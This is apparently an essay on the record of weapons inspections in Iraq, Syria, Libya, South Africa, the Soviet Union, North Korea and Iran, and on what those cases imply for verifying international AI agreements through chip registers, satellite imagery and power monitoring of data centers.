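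The growth medium case is encouraging for AI because inspectors exposed a hidden activity by tracing its supplies. AI inspectors could compare the chips a country has bought with the chips it can show them, though smuggling would leave gaps in the purchase records.

In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed much of its undeclared stockpile, without witnesses and with few records. It wanted to hide how much it had once had, so it could not later prove that the weapons were gone. Kamel told UN officials in 1995 that he had ordered the weapons destroyed, but the officials had no complete records to confirm this.

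Inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and returned in November 2002. In less than four months, the UN team responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, led by Hans Blix, carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found a few empty chemical warheads and oversaw the destruction of missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but found no active chemical or biological programme. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Blix was more cautious because many old discrepancies remained.

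The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led search team with access to captured officials and documents, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had no militarily significant stockpiles of banned weapons and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. American troops later found about 5,000 chemical shells, warheads and bombs, but these had been made before 1991. The inspectors had been right that there was no sign of an active programme, though they could not have ruled out leftover weapons.

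Unexplained gaps in Syria's declaration pointed to real concealment, while by 2003 many of the gaps in Iraq's came from weapons that no longer existed and records that nobody had kept. A government that secretly deleted forbidden model weights could end up in Iraq's position, because it would struggle to prove that it hadn't kept a copy. An AI agreement would benefit from requiring witnesses whenever a party destroys something it held illegally, and from making it safe to admit having held it.

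### Visits to Soviet biological laboratories

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that was civilian in name. In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a weapons accident but knew little about Biopreparat until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

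Britain and the United States raised the matter privately with Moscow, which agreed to let their experts visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Pasechnik had told them where to go and what to look for. The hosts had prepared the sites, gave long speeches and avoided questions. The visitors still saw equipment on a scale that defensive research couldn't easily explain, including a chamber suited to testing germs with explosives. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, a staff member let slip that the institute was working with smallpox, although the only officially approved Soviet stock was in Moscow. The visitors went home convinced that they had seen an offensive programme, though their hosts maintained that it was defensive.

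Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, was one of the Soviet experts who visited American sites in December 1991. He concluded that the United States no longer had an offensive programme. By his account, officials in Moscow wanted the delegation to report that it still had one. Alibek left for the United States in 1992 and described the Soviet programme in detail. An accurate inspection may do little to reassure a government if its officials have reasons to report a different finding.

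President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to allow visits to each other's non-military biological sites. Western teams went to Russian plants in October 1993 and January 1994, and Russian teams then visited pharmaceutical plants in the West. The three governments never agreed on how to visit military laboratories, and the visits stopped. Because the Russian military's main biological laboratories stayed closed, outsiders still can't say how much of the programme ended.

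In this case, inspectors used the visits to check what a defector had already revealed. Someone who had worked on a secret training run could similarly tell AI inspectors which data center to visit, when they would otherwise have little reason to choose one over another.

### Libya's missing shells

Libya seemed to cooperate fully. After secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi's government renounced chemical and nuclear weapons in December 2003 and joined the Chemical Weapons Convention weeks later. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent and more than 3,500 unfilled bombs. Inspectors verified in 2004 that the bombs had been destroyed. Libya had destroyed about half of the mustard agent by February 2011, when an equipment failure and then a civil war interrupted the work.

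Gaddafi's government fell that August. Within months, the new authorities declared a further stock of several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent, and more of the agent in plastic containers. OPCW inspectors examined the shells in January 2012 and confirmed that they were chemical weapons.

There is no public sign that inspectors suspected the shells existed. Syria had a large and active programme, so samples, interviews and attacks repeatedly contradicted its false declaration. Libya left a comparatively small, finished stock off its list and didn't use it. Such a stock may produce no inconsistency for inspectors to notice. A copy of a model's weights on a disconnected drive would be even harder to notice, since it takes up almost no space and its owner can leave it untouched for years.

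### South Africa's bombs

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. At first it declared its nuclear material to the IAEA without mentioning the bombs. Inspectors began checking that declaration in November 1991, and in March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the weapons and promised the inspectors full access.

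Although South Africa cooperated with inspectors, early calculations suggested that an enrichment plant might have produced more weapons-grade uranium than the country had declared. The inspectors worked through years of the plant's operating records, interviewed staff and examined former weapons facilities. They concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have made, within the normal margin of error. They also watched South Africa make its nuclear test shafts in the Kalahari Desert unusable.

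South Africa had destroyed most of its bomb designs, partly to prevent their spread, but it had kept the plant records, which turned out to be more useful for checking how much material it had made. For a data center, the equivalent might be power and chip-use logs, which could help inspectors estimate how much computation took place without seeing a company's algorithms.

However, a host that is open about one programme can still hide another. The South African government also had a secret chemical and biological programme, Project Coast, and much of what the public knows about it came from the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's hearings in 1998.

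### What these cases leave out

Libya and Syria are the two countries that declared chemical weapons under the convention and later had their governments overthrown. Both had left weapons out of their declarations. These cases don't prove that every declaration is false, because dictatorships that end in civil war may be unusually likely to cheat. Other declarations could still be incomplete, though, since nobody has opened those governments' archives in the same way. If, for instance, one in five cheating governments lost power and had its secrets exposed, there would be about four undiscovered cheats for every known one.

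Counting only secrets that emerged later would also make inspections look worse than they are, because it would leave out hosts that complied and violations that inspectors caught promptly. In 1992, for example, IAEA inspectors noticed a discrepancy in North Korea's account of its plutonium within months of their first visit.

Deterred cheating is even harder to count, but there is some evidence of it from Iraq. Former officials told the Iraq Survey Group that Saddam Hussein's government had planned to keep some banned weapons after the Gulf War, but decided to destroy them when the early inspections proved more intrusive than expected. This is one of the few documented cases in which inspections made a government give up weapons that inspectors hadn't found. But Iraq was also under sanctions and had just lost a war, so ordinary inspections may not have the same effect.

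Hosts that invite inspectors also differ from those that don't. South Africa had already decided to disarm when the IAEA arrived, and the new Syrian government wanted to expose its predecessor. Their cooperation shows how much inspectors can accomplish when a host wants them to succeed, but it is much weaker evidence of what they could get from a government that has something to hide.

### How the inspectors did

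The table scores each case on the three kinds of detection described at the start: finding a hidden site, finding inconsistencies in a declaration and producing proof that others accept. The scores cover what inspectors achieved before the later revelations and involve some judgement.

Consent-based inspectors did best at finding inconsistencies, at least when the hidden program was large or still active. They rarely found a hidden site without a defector, foreign intelligence or a new government to direct them. Inspectors under a consent-based AI agreement might therefore learn that a developer's account was wrong, but they would need other sources to locate an undeclared data center.

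| Case | Found a hidden site? | Found inconsistencies? | Produced proof others accepted? | How the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, chemical, 2013–2024 | Partly: Syria admitted to some sites under questioning, but the weapons stayed hidden | Yes, from 2014 | Partly: most members accepted that Syria had cheated, but Russia did not | A new government opened sites and archives |
| Iraq, nuclear, before 1991 | No | No | No | War, then imposed inspections and a defector |
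| Iraq, imposed inspections, 1991–1998 | Yes, with help from intelligence | Yes | Yes, for the nuclear and biological programmes | Inspections, a defector and captured documents |
| Iraq, imposed inspections, 2002–2003 | No active site existed | Yes, but many came from poor records of destroyed weapons | No: the United States and Britain did not accept the lack of evidence as reassurance | Invasion and a search of the country |
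| Soviet Union and Russia, biological, 1991–1994 | No: a defector had identified the main sites | Yes | Partly: the visits convinced Britain and the United States, but the hosts disputed the findings | Defectors and Yeltsin's admission |
| Libya, chemical, 2004–2011 | No | No public sign of it | No | A new government declared the shells |
| South Africa, nuclear, 1991–1993 | No: the government disclosed its weapons sites | Yes, and inspectors resolved the main one | Yes, that its account was consistent | The government's own disclosure |

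## Why states did not ask for challenge inspections

From 2014 the OPCW had good reason to think that Syria's declaration was false, yet no member demanded a challenge inspection there or anywhere else. Governments rarely publish their reasons for not acting, so most explanations come from former officials and outside scholars. The best way to check these explanations is to compare the few occasions when someone asked to see a suspect site with those when a government made an accusation but did not ask for access.

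### Romania and North Korea

The nearest thing to a challenge inspection that anyone has formally requested is the IAEA's special inspection, and the agency has attempted only two.

In May 1992 Romania told the agency that it had discovered unreported laboratory work from December 1985, under Nicolae Ceaușescu's communist government. Scientists had processed nuclear fuel on a small scale to separate plutonium. Romania's new government asked for a special inspection to confirm this. The agency's 35-state Board of Governors passed no resolution and sent the matter to the UN Security Council "for information purposes" only, according to UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020). Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, wrote that paper and *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* (2010), which notes that the affair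 made no headlines. Romania's leaders were exposing a dead dictator, so the inspection did them very little harm.

North Korea had much more to lose. It gave the agency its first declaration of nuclear material in May 1992. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet On DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2003), inspectors soon found from their samples that the declared plutonium did not match the waste from producing it, which suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it admitted. The agency asked to visit two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and North Korea refused.

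In February 1993 the agency's Director General, Hans Blix, invoked the special inspection procedure. His staff showed the Board American satellite photographs of the sites. The Board declared access "essential and urgent", which legally obliged North Korea to grant it. North Korea refused again and announced on 12 March that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the Security Council, which called on the country to comply but imposed no sanctions.

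North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect. In May 1994 it hurriedly unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that kept inspectors from reconstructing the reactor's history, which could have shown how much plutonium the reactor had made. That October it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for new power reactors. This deal, the Agreed Framework, required North Korea to return to full compliance only before the key nuclear parts for the new reactors arrived. North Korea never returned to full compliance, and the special inspection never took place.

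The procedure partly worked. The Board could find North Korea in breach without proving how much plutonium it had hidden, because the refusal was itself a violation. But the agency had no means of penalizing North Korea for refusing.

### Two searches that found nothing

The United States twice pressed for access outside any treaty procedure during the 1990s, and both times its suspicions led to an empty search.

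In July 1993 the United States accused the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship on its way to Iran, of carrying two chemicals used to make mustard and nerve agents. The Chemical Weapons Convention was open for signature but would not enter into force for another four years. American warships and aircraft followed the ship, which spent weeks at sea, unable to dock. China eventually agreed to a search at the Saudi port of Dammam, with American experts advising the inspectors. The inspectors found neither chemical. Washington said it had acted on good intelligence and refused to apologise. Chinese commentators still cite the *Yinhe* as an example of American bullying. This matters for AI because any serious agreement would probably need both countries.

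The other case began in 1998, when American intelligence noticed large-scale digging at Kumchang-ri in North Korea, near the frozen reactor. Officials suspected a secret reactor or plutonium plant. The Agreed Framework gave them no right to inspect the site, and North Korea at first asked for $300 million to let them in. In March 1999 it agreed to a visit. The United States denied paying for access but announced food aid and a potato-growing project. In May an American team spent several days in an unfinished and mostly empty network of tunnels and concluded that the site, as built, suited neither a reactor nor a plutonium plant. The months of bargaining had given North Korea time to change its plans, so the visit could not show what the tunnels had originally been for.

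### Accusations that nobody tested

In 2000 the United States alleged that Iran, a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, was still making chemical weapons and had several thousand tonnes of chemical agent. Iran denied it. The United States did not request a challenge inspection. Yet John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, told diplomats in January 2002 that such inspections might sometimes be the best way to resolve a concern. Tucker records that Cuba accused the United States of violating the convention at Guantánamo Bay but did not ask for an inspection either.

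The IAEA did not demand a special inspection in Syria. Israel destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in the east of the country, in September 2007, and the United States published intelligence the next spring identifying it as an unfinished nuclear reactor. Syria let IAEA inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and their samples contained particles of chemically processed uranium. Syria then refused to let them return or see other sites that might have been connected with the reactor. In November 2010, shortly after leaving the agency, Heinonen urged it to demand a special inspection at once. He thought Syria might be the first member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to have built a reactor of this kind on such a scale without reporting it.

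The agency did not make the request. In 2011 it reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and the Board found Syria in breach and referred it to the Security Council, which took no action.

Syria is the hardest case because OPCW members had more than one way to request an inspection there. On 27 September 2013 the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a special plan for disarming Syria of chemical weapons. It required inspection of any further site that a member identified as part of Syria's chemical weapons programme. A Security Council resolution endorsed the plan and gave inspectors "unfettered access" to "any and all sites" (van Ham, van der Meer and Ellahi, *Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead*, 2017).

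This right was stronger than the one in Article IX of the convention, under which a host can spend up to five days negotiating before it opens the site. It was also one-sided, since Syria gained no matching right to name sites elsewhere. As the one safeguard for the host, the Director-General could reject a claim as unwarranted, and members could consult before asking for a visit, according to The Trench's *Draft decision of the OPCW Executive Council on Syrian CW destruction*. There is no public record of any member using the right.

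Members chose other methods instead of challenge inspections. In November 2016 the Council ordered inspections twice a year at Barzah, a government research centre outside Damascus. Inspectors went there twice in 2017 and found no banned chemicals. In April 2018, after a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian sites, including 76 at Barzah. Greengarden, in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that Paul Walker, an arms control specialist, asked why the United States had not requested an inspection if it knew enough about these sites to bomb them.

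### Protecting intelligence sources

A government may choose not to request a challenge inspection in order to protect its spies or its intercepts. A request must include the information behind the concern, but the experts at Tucker's 2002 workshop pointed out that the government need not reveal its sources and can make the request with evidence well short of proof. They still expected anything it told the Executive Council to leak, because members pass information on to their governments. The inspectors would also need precise details to know where to look and what to ask.

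Tucker suspected that this worry explained American restraint over Iran. The explanation may be right, since a claim about thousands of tonnes of hidden agent probably rested on secret sources, but no public document confirms it.

The other cases mostly count against this explanation. The United States let the IAEA show U.S. satellite photographs of North Korea. It named the *Yinhe* and the cargo it expected to find aboard. It had published its evidence on the Syrian reactor more than two years before Heinonen called for an inspection. In 2018 it bombed three suspected chemical weapons sites, which made its suspicions about them public.

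Greengarden argues that a request against Syria could have relied on the thousands of videos that victims and witnesses posted online. That argument is incomplete, because the videos showed attacks, not the places where the government kept its chemicals, and finding those places still took intelligence.

The concern would be more serious for AI if the evidence came from an employee. A request that describes a particular training run might expose the employee if only a few dozen people knew about the run, whereas satellite photographs of a data center reveal little about who took them.

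### Fear of a counter-inspection

An accused country can respond by requesting an inspection of its accuser. Tucker lists the possibility of a retaliatory request among the considerations that would affect a government's timing and choice of target. Iran, for example, could have answered an American request by asking to inspect an American military laboratory. The United States had already tried to weaken challenge inspections in 1991 to protect its own secrets.

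Greengarden thinks that the United States could have reduced this risk in Syria by making a joint request with its allies. If Syria had retaliated anyway, he expects that the Executive Council would have blocked its request as frivolous. But Syria's counter-inspection would probably have gone ahead, because blocking any request takes 31 votes, and Greengarden himself counts only 12 Council members, including the United States, as likely supporters of a request against Syria. A joint request could even have made matters worse, because Syria might have named all the allies in its own request, and none of them could then have voted on it.

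The risk of retaliation was therefore real, but it explains only some of the cases. States cannot retaliate against the IAEA by demanding to inspect it, because it has no nuclear plants, yet it has also hardly ever used its right. The 2013 decision on Syria applied only to Syria, although Syria could still have retaliated under Article IX.

The United States was willing to fire missiles at Syria but could still have feared a counter-inspection, because a missile strike gives the other side no legal right to inspect an American laboratory. For a country with leading AI companies, too, a counter-inspection could be the most harmful consequence of making an accusation.

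### The cost of finding nothing

If inspectors find no proof, the accuser can end up worse off than if it had never asked for the inspection, as the earlier calculation showed. Asada, whom Greengarden quotes, warns that a country might be declared "innocent" after an inspection while other members still doubt it. Laura Holgate, a former White House official, said that if investigators sent to Syria found nothing, Russia could use the result to discredit the OPCW.

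The search of the *Yinhe* supports this explanation, since it found no evidence and left the United States facing a diplomatic grievance. The case of Barzah also supports it. Two visits there had found nothing before the 2018 strikes, and a third clean result, from an inspection the United States had requested, would have made the strikes much harder to justify.

At Kumchang-ri, by contrast, the Americans found an empty tunnel and relations did not collapse. William Perry, President Clinton's envoy, visited Pyongyang the same month. North Korea had allowed the inspection as part of a wider bargain and had received something in return, so neither side needed to treat the outcome as a humiliation. The damage from an empty search seems to depend on how publicly the accuser has committed itself beforehand.

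The 2002 workshop reached much the same conclusion. Because nobody had requested an inspection for five years, people had come to expect the first one to expose a clear violation. Tucker's experts wanted governments to promise less and to describe an inspection as a way to clarify a concern. They thought inspectors might at best find a "whiff of cordite". They also wanted the accuser to say from the start that a lack of proof would not establish innocence. That advice is sensible, but a host has little reason to cooperate if the accuser announces in advance that no result will clear it.

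States could fear an empty result even more with AI. Records are easy to delete, so an accuser would have to expect many searches to find no proof even when its suspicion was correct.

### Powerful friends and unpunished refusals

Russia, and usually China, protected Syria, but this did not make a challenge inspection impossible. Under the Council's voting rules, Greengarden's 12 likely supporters would have been enough to keep it from blocking one, even without the American vote.

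The decision to inspect Barzah was harder to pass because it needed the approval of two thirds of the Council, or 28 members. Members that found those 28 votes could surely have found a dozen for a challenge inspection.

A patron matters more after the inspection. In its 2013 resolution, the Security Council threatened measures against Syria if it broke its obligations, but Russia could veto them. Russia and China blocked Western proposals for sanctions over chemical attacks, and Russia ended the joint UN and OPCW investigation that had identified those responsible. According to van Ham and colleagues, the 2013 arrangements also made it less clear who should deal with violations, because they divided that responsibility between the OPCW and the UN. Governments began to rely more on the Security Council, where Syria's allies had vetoes, and less on the convention's own procedures.

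Still, patrons did not prevent every penalty. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 despite Russia's opposition, and the IAEA's Board found Syria in breach over the reactor although Russia and China voted against the finding. Neither decision gave inspectors access to a closed site.

States without reliable allies can also refuse inspections with few consequences. North Korea refused the special inspection in 1993, but the Security Council did not impose sanctions until North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. In the meantime, the United States promised it two new reactors. A government that suspects a violation has little reason to request an inspection if it expects a refusal and a weak response from other governments.

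Iraq is the main counterexample. It gave way repeatedly in the 1990s because it was under sanctions and the Security Council was prepared to use force. Syria also agreed to give up its declared chemical weapons in 2013 under threat of American attack. The lack of consequences explains more cases than the votes, the patrons or the fear of exposing spies, and it applies to both nuclear and chemical inspections.

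It also suggests that the drafters of an AI agreement should focus on agreeing what happens to a state that refuses an inspection. Without that, states might never invoke a right of inspection, even if the agreement makes it as easy to invoke as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

### Softer ways of asking

Governments may also have chosen not to request challenge inspections because milder methods were available. The OPCW has dealt with members' failures through informal clarifications, technical assistance visits and deadlines set by the Executive Council. Trapp judges that these methods worked well until chemical attacks in Syria divided the members.

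The IAEA has had similar successes. In 2004 it found inconsistencies in Egypt's reports of its nuclear material, and by 2008 it had resolved them without a special inspection. By UNIDIR's count, the Director General had reported breaches by eight states to the Board by 2020, and only Romania and North Korea faced a request for a special inspection. None of the eight had an Additional Protocol in force at the time, so the IAEA could not use complementary access as a milder method.

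In addition to the Declaration Assessment Team, the OPCW created a Fact-Finding Mission in Syria in 2014 to establish whether attacks had involved toxic chemicals. Van Ham and colleagues admire this flexibility. A challenge inspection might have led Syria to expel the teams already in the country. The war also made access difficult. After the Douma attack, shooting and a hostile crowd helped to keep the Fact-Finding Mission out of the town for about a week.

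But these methods depended on Syria's cooperation, and Syria used that to delay an inspection at Barzah. It learned on 19 January 2017 that inspectors were coming but postponed the visit, citing security, and they arrived on 25 February, more than five weeks later. They did not see every part of the site. In a challenge inspection under Article IX, Syria would have had to let them in within about five days.

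Members also kept using the milder methods after these had largely stopped working. Once Syria had shut out the assessment team's lead expert in 2021, members had much less access to lose, but they still did not ask for a challenge inspection. In October 2025 the Executive Council itself referred to "more than 11 years of obstruction" by Assad's government, in the OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025). The availability of milder methods may explain why members held back in Syria for the first few years, but it hardly explains why they did so for the last three.

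They explain even less about Iran's alleged chemical stockpile, since no agreed mission ever went to look for it.

A legal dispute makes it harder for states to move from milder methods, such as consultation, to a challenge inspection. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a member must exhaust all consultations before requesting one. The European Union disagrees, and the drafting history supports its position. An earlier draft said that members "shall make every effort" to clarify the matter first, but negotiators changed this to "should, whenever possible". An accuser could therefore proceed despite the objection, but it would have to answer a procedural complaint as well as prove its case.

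Participants in the 2002 workshop expected many countries to see an unannounced request as a "slap in the face", but consulting privately first would alert a violator, who could then start moving the evidence.

### A tool that nobody has tried

The first challenge inspection would set a precedent for all later ones, so governments may be waiting for a perfect case. Tucker feared that a badly run inspection would weaken the convention's power to deter. His experts wanted one or two inspections a year so that they would become routine, but struggled to find a suitable first target, because a trivial violation would waste the precedent and a serious one would cause a political fight. Some asked whether a member should request an inspection just to test the procedure, but others thought a baseless request could do as much harm as never requesting one.

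The longer states go without requesting a challenge inspection, the more hostile a request seems. By 2002, the experts no longer regarded challenge inspections as a normal part of the convention.

Something similar happened at the IAEA. While strengthening safeguards after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the Board decided that special inspections should take place on "rare occasions only". Heinonen complains that some people took this to mean never. In his reading, they should be rare only because most states give the agency no reason to ask. The agency's one disputed request then set a discouraging example. It led North Korea to announce within weeks that it was withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the agency has not made another.

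This account fits most of the long period in which no state requested a challenge inspection, but not the start of it. The right to request one had not yet acquired its reputation when the Chemical Weapons Convention was three years old and the United States was accusing Iran. The account also fits poorly with the special right that members created for Syria in 2013. Nobody used that right either, even though it applied to only one country and one disarmament plan, so a failure would have done less damage to Article IX.

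In an AI agreement, a quota of visits that begins in the first year would avoid this problem.

### What deterrence can explain

The more hopeful explanation for the lack of requests is that deterrence worked, which may be true for many countries. More than 190 states have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and most have never faced a serious public accusation of violating it.

Deterrence cannot explain why no state requested a challenge inspection in Syria, which joined the convention, kept some of its weapons and went on using them. Nor does it explain why the United States chose not to request one in Iran. Deterrence can account for an absence of violations, but the United States said it believed Iran was violating the convention. Whether or not that belief was right, challenge inspections exist to settle such suspicions.

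Both claims can be true. Some governments may have complied because they feared an inspection, even though their accusers would never have requested one. Such a deterrent lasts only until a government considering cheating notices that other accusations have not led to inspections.

### Whether an unused right helps in bargaining

Defenders of challenge inspections can reply that the right to request one is mainly useful as leverage. A host may agree to an informal visit because it knows the alternative is a formal and more embarrassing one. If so, the right would affect what states agree to in private, and a count of formal requests would not include those cases.

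The nearest thing to evidence comes from Heinonen, who says that the IAEA could have invoked special inspections in South Korea and Libya but did not need to, because both countries gave it all the access it requested. However, both governments seem to have cooperated to clear their names, not to avoid a special inspection. South Korea disclosed experiments that had enriched milligrams of uranium when it submitted its first declaration under the Additional Protocol in August 2004. Libya had already decided to give up its weapons programmes.

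Syria is a better test because it would have preferred to keep inspectors out. It admitted the IAEA to the bombed reactor site in June 2008, when the agency could in principle have demanded a special inspection. That might count as a small success for the unused right. Syria then kept inspectors away for three years, and the agency never demanded a special inspection. In October 2011, four months after the Board had found it in breach, Syria offered to discuss access to the site again, but it set conditions and left out the other places the agency wanted to see. The formal finding seems to have moved Syria a little, after three years in which the mere existence of the right had not.

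North Korea's refusal also led to a bargain under which the IAEA kept inspectors at the frozen reactor and plutonium plant from 1994 to 2002. That was probably more access than it would have had without the crisis, but it took the offer of new reactors and a real danger of war to get it. The Americans obtained a visit to Kumchang-ri with no legal right to one, after months of negotiation and with food aid as part of the deal. A right of inspection might have reduced the concessions needed, but nobody has shown that it would have.

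The possibility of a challenge inspection may still have encouraged frank answers when several members of the Chemical Weapons Convention settled their doubts about one another through private clarification. To show this, researchers would need records of a government deciding to open a building because it feared a formal request. Until such records appear, AI negotiators would be unwise to accept weak routine access in the hope that a right to request challenge inspections will make up for it, if states do not use that right.

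### Iran since June 2025

A state can also block inspections that need no accusation, as Iran has done. Its safeguards agreement requires it to admit IAEA inspectors to its declared nuclear sites. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed several of these sites, including the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed facilities since.

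Before the attacks, the agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a bomb. Iran has not said what happened to the uranium. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

The agency reported on 13 November that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. It acknowledged that the attacks had created an "unprecedented situation" and asked Iran, which denies wanting a bomb, to consider gradual steps that would allow inspectors to return.

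A special inspection would add little here, because Iran is already refusing access that the ordinary rules require. Military action meant to stop its nuclear programme has also made that refusal less informative. Iran could be hiding material for a weapon, but after being bombed in two successive years, it has another reason to keep inspectors out, since their reports might show its attackers what survived.

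On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). They told the IAEA Board that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning and that the agency had long been ready. The agency's only inspections in Iran during the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr nuclear power plant.

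## What inspectors could find at data centers and in training runs

Inspectors may find little even if the host admits them promptly. They can examine a data center's physical features much as they would a factory's, but without special tools they can learn almost nothing about what its computers are computing. The evidence about what inspectors could find comes from design studies, simulations and a few experiments on real chips.

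### Seeing a data center from outside

Large data centers are hard to hide because they produce a lot of heat. A site with 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for training, gives off about 10 megawatts (MW), according to *How to Catch a GPU*, and needs cooling towers or large chillers. The computers would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building would stand out in a satellite image. A site with 1,000 chips, however, can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hotel or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

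The researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that picks out data centers. It found every site above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. *How to Catch a GPU* bases its estimate of what satellites can find on this single test and acknowledges that intelligence agencies may do better.

Searching a whole country for data centers is harder than recognising one at a given site. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that public lists of data centers vary in completeness. Epoch AI, a research organisation, looks for the largest sites using satellite images, building permits and company documents. It says it may miss obscure sites below 100 MW, as quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*. That threshold is ten times the size at which Clymer's program began to fail. Epoch AI's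 estimates of a site's cooling capacity can be wrong by a factor of two, so images give only a rough idea of how many chips are inside.

Sales records cover more of the world's chips than images do. Epoch AI has located the sites that house about 15% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips, but it has identified the companies that own 15.7 million, or about 78%. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough for 100 hidden clusters of 10,000 chips each. The paper concludes that nobody can rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips that a state is actively hiding, though a site near the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

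Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centers. They doubt that a verification system could rely on such searches unless only sites with more than about 50,000 chips mattered. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory. UN inspectors in Iraq exposed the country's biological weapons programme in a similar way, by tracing its supplies. Tracking from the factory would miss the millions of chips that manufacturers sold before it began.

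### Searching by electricity use

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) comes closest to giving a probability of finding hidden sites. It covers clusters as small as 16 H100s, the most that one draft treaty would leave unregistered. With cooling, a cluster of that size uses about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Most businesses close at night, so their electricity use is much less steady. In a sample of 796 larger buildings, only six had a load as steady as a training cluster's.

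Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at about 4,000 sites, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts by Parshall's estimate. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut annual theft by more than 80%.

This method would not reveal a cluster that shared a meter with a much larger business, so inspectors would have to visit. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough power to hide a 16-chip cluster. If inspectors visit a random fraction *f* of these sites, and *k* of them hold a hidden cluster, the chance of missing every one is

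(1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Completing a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations within two years would take about 131 of these clusters. Inspectors who visited 2.3% of the candidate sites in that time would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the clusters. That comes to about 2,650 visits a year, close to the number of verification activities the IAEA carries out worldwide. American workplace safety officials make more than ten times as many inspections, about 30,000 a year.

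| Size of the hidden run | Visits a year for a 95% chance of finding a 16-chip cluster | Visits a year in the worst case Parshall considers |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> operations | about 24,100 | about 40,000 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations | about 2,650 | about 6,700 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> operations | about 270 | about 800 |

Smaller runs are harder to catch because they need fewer hidden sites. The figures also assume that inspectors always find a cluster when they visit its site. If they found only half of the clusters at the sites they visited, they would need twice as many visits.

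A more serious limitation is that Parshall assumes the data from the grid and from customers' meters can be trusted, and leaves out sites that generate their own power off the grid. Those choices may be reasonable for a government looking for lawbreakers on its own territory. But a rival government would have to rely on a utility that the suspected state might control, and is unlikely to be allowed to enter thousands of ordinary businesses. The estimates are therefore more useful for judging how the United States could police its own companies than how China could check the United States.

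### Inside a declared data center

Inspectors at a declared site could start by counting the chips. Scher and Thiergart propose a register of every AI chip and its location, which inspectors would check by reading the unique identifiers of a random sample. If a host had secretly removed 1,000 of its 100,000 registered chips, inspectors who checked 300 randomly chosen entries would have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one chip was missing.

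A chip count is valid only for the day of the visit. Cameras and tamper-evident seals could show whether anyone moved or altered the chips afterwards, and monitors at the gates could check what leaves, as American inspectors did at Votkinsk. Scher and Thiergart estimate that countries could be ready to count chips within a year and to monitor perimeters within two. These methods reveal few of the host's secrets, because a camera pointed at a rack of computers shows little about the software.

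Inspectors would find it harder to tell whether the building also holds unregistered chips. They can look for locked rooms and compare the power entering the building with the power that the registered chips use. Parshall suggests combining grid data with readings from meters inside declared sites to make this comparison. By the study's figures, a site with 100,000 H100s would use about 160 MW, including cooling. A meter accurate to 0.5% could be wrong by 0.8 MW, enough to run about 500 more chips.

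Cooling would be a larger source of error, since it can add 30% to 110% to the electricity the computers use. Unless inspectors measured it separately, a host could blame the electricity used by thousands of hidden chips on an inefficient cooling system.

An agreement that required chips to stay switched off would be much easier to check, because a chip without power cannot compute. *How to Catch a GPU* treats a complete shutdown as the last resort when other methods leave doubt. But a shutdown also stops permitted work, so few hosts would accept one for long.

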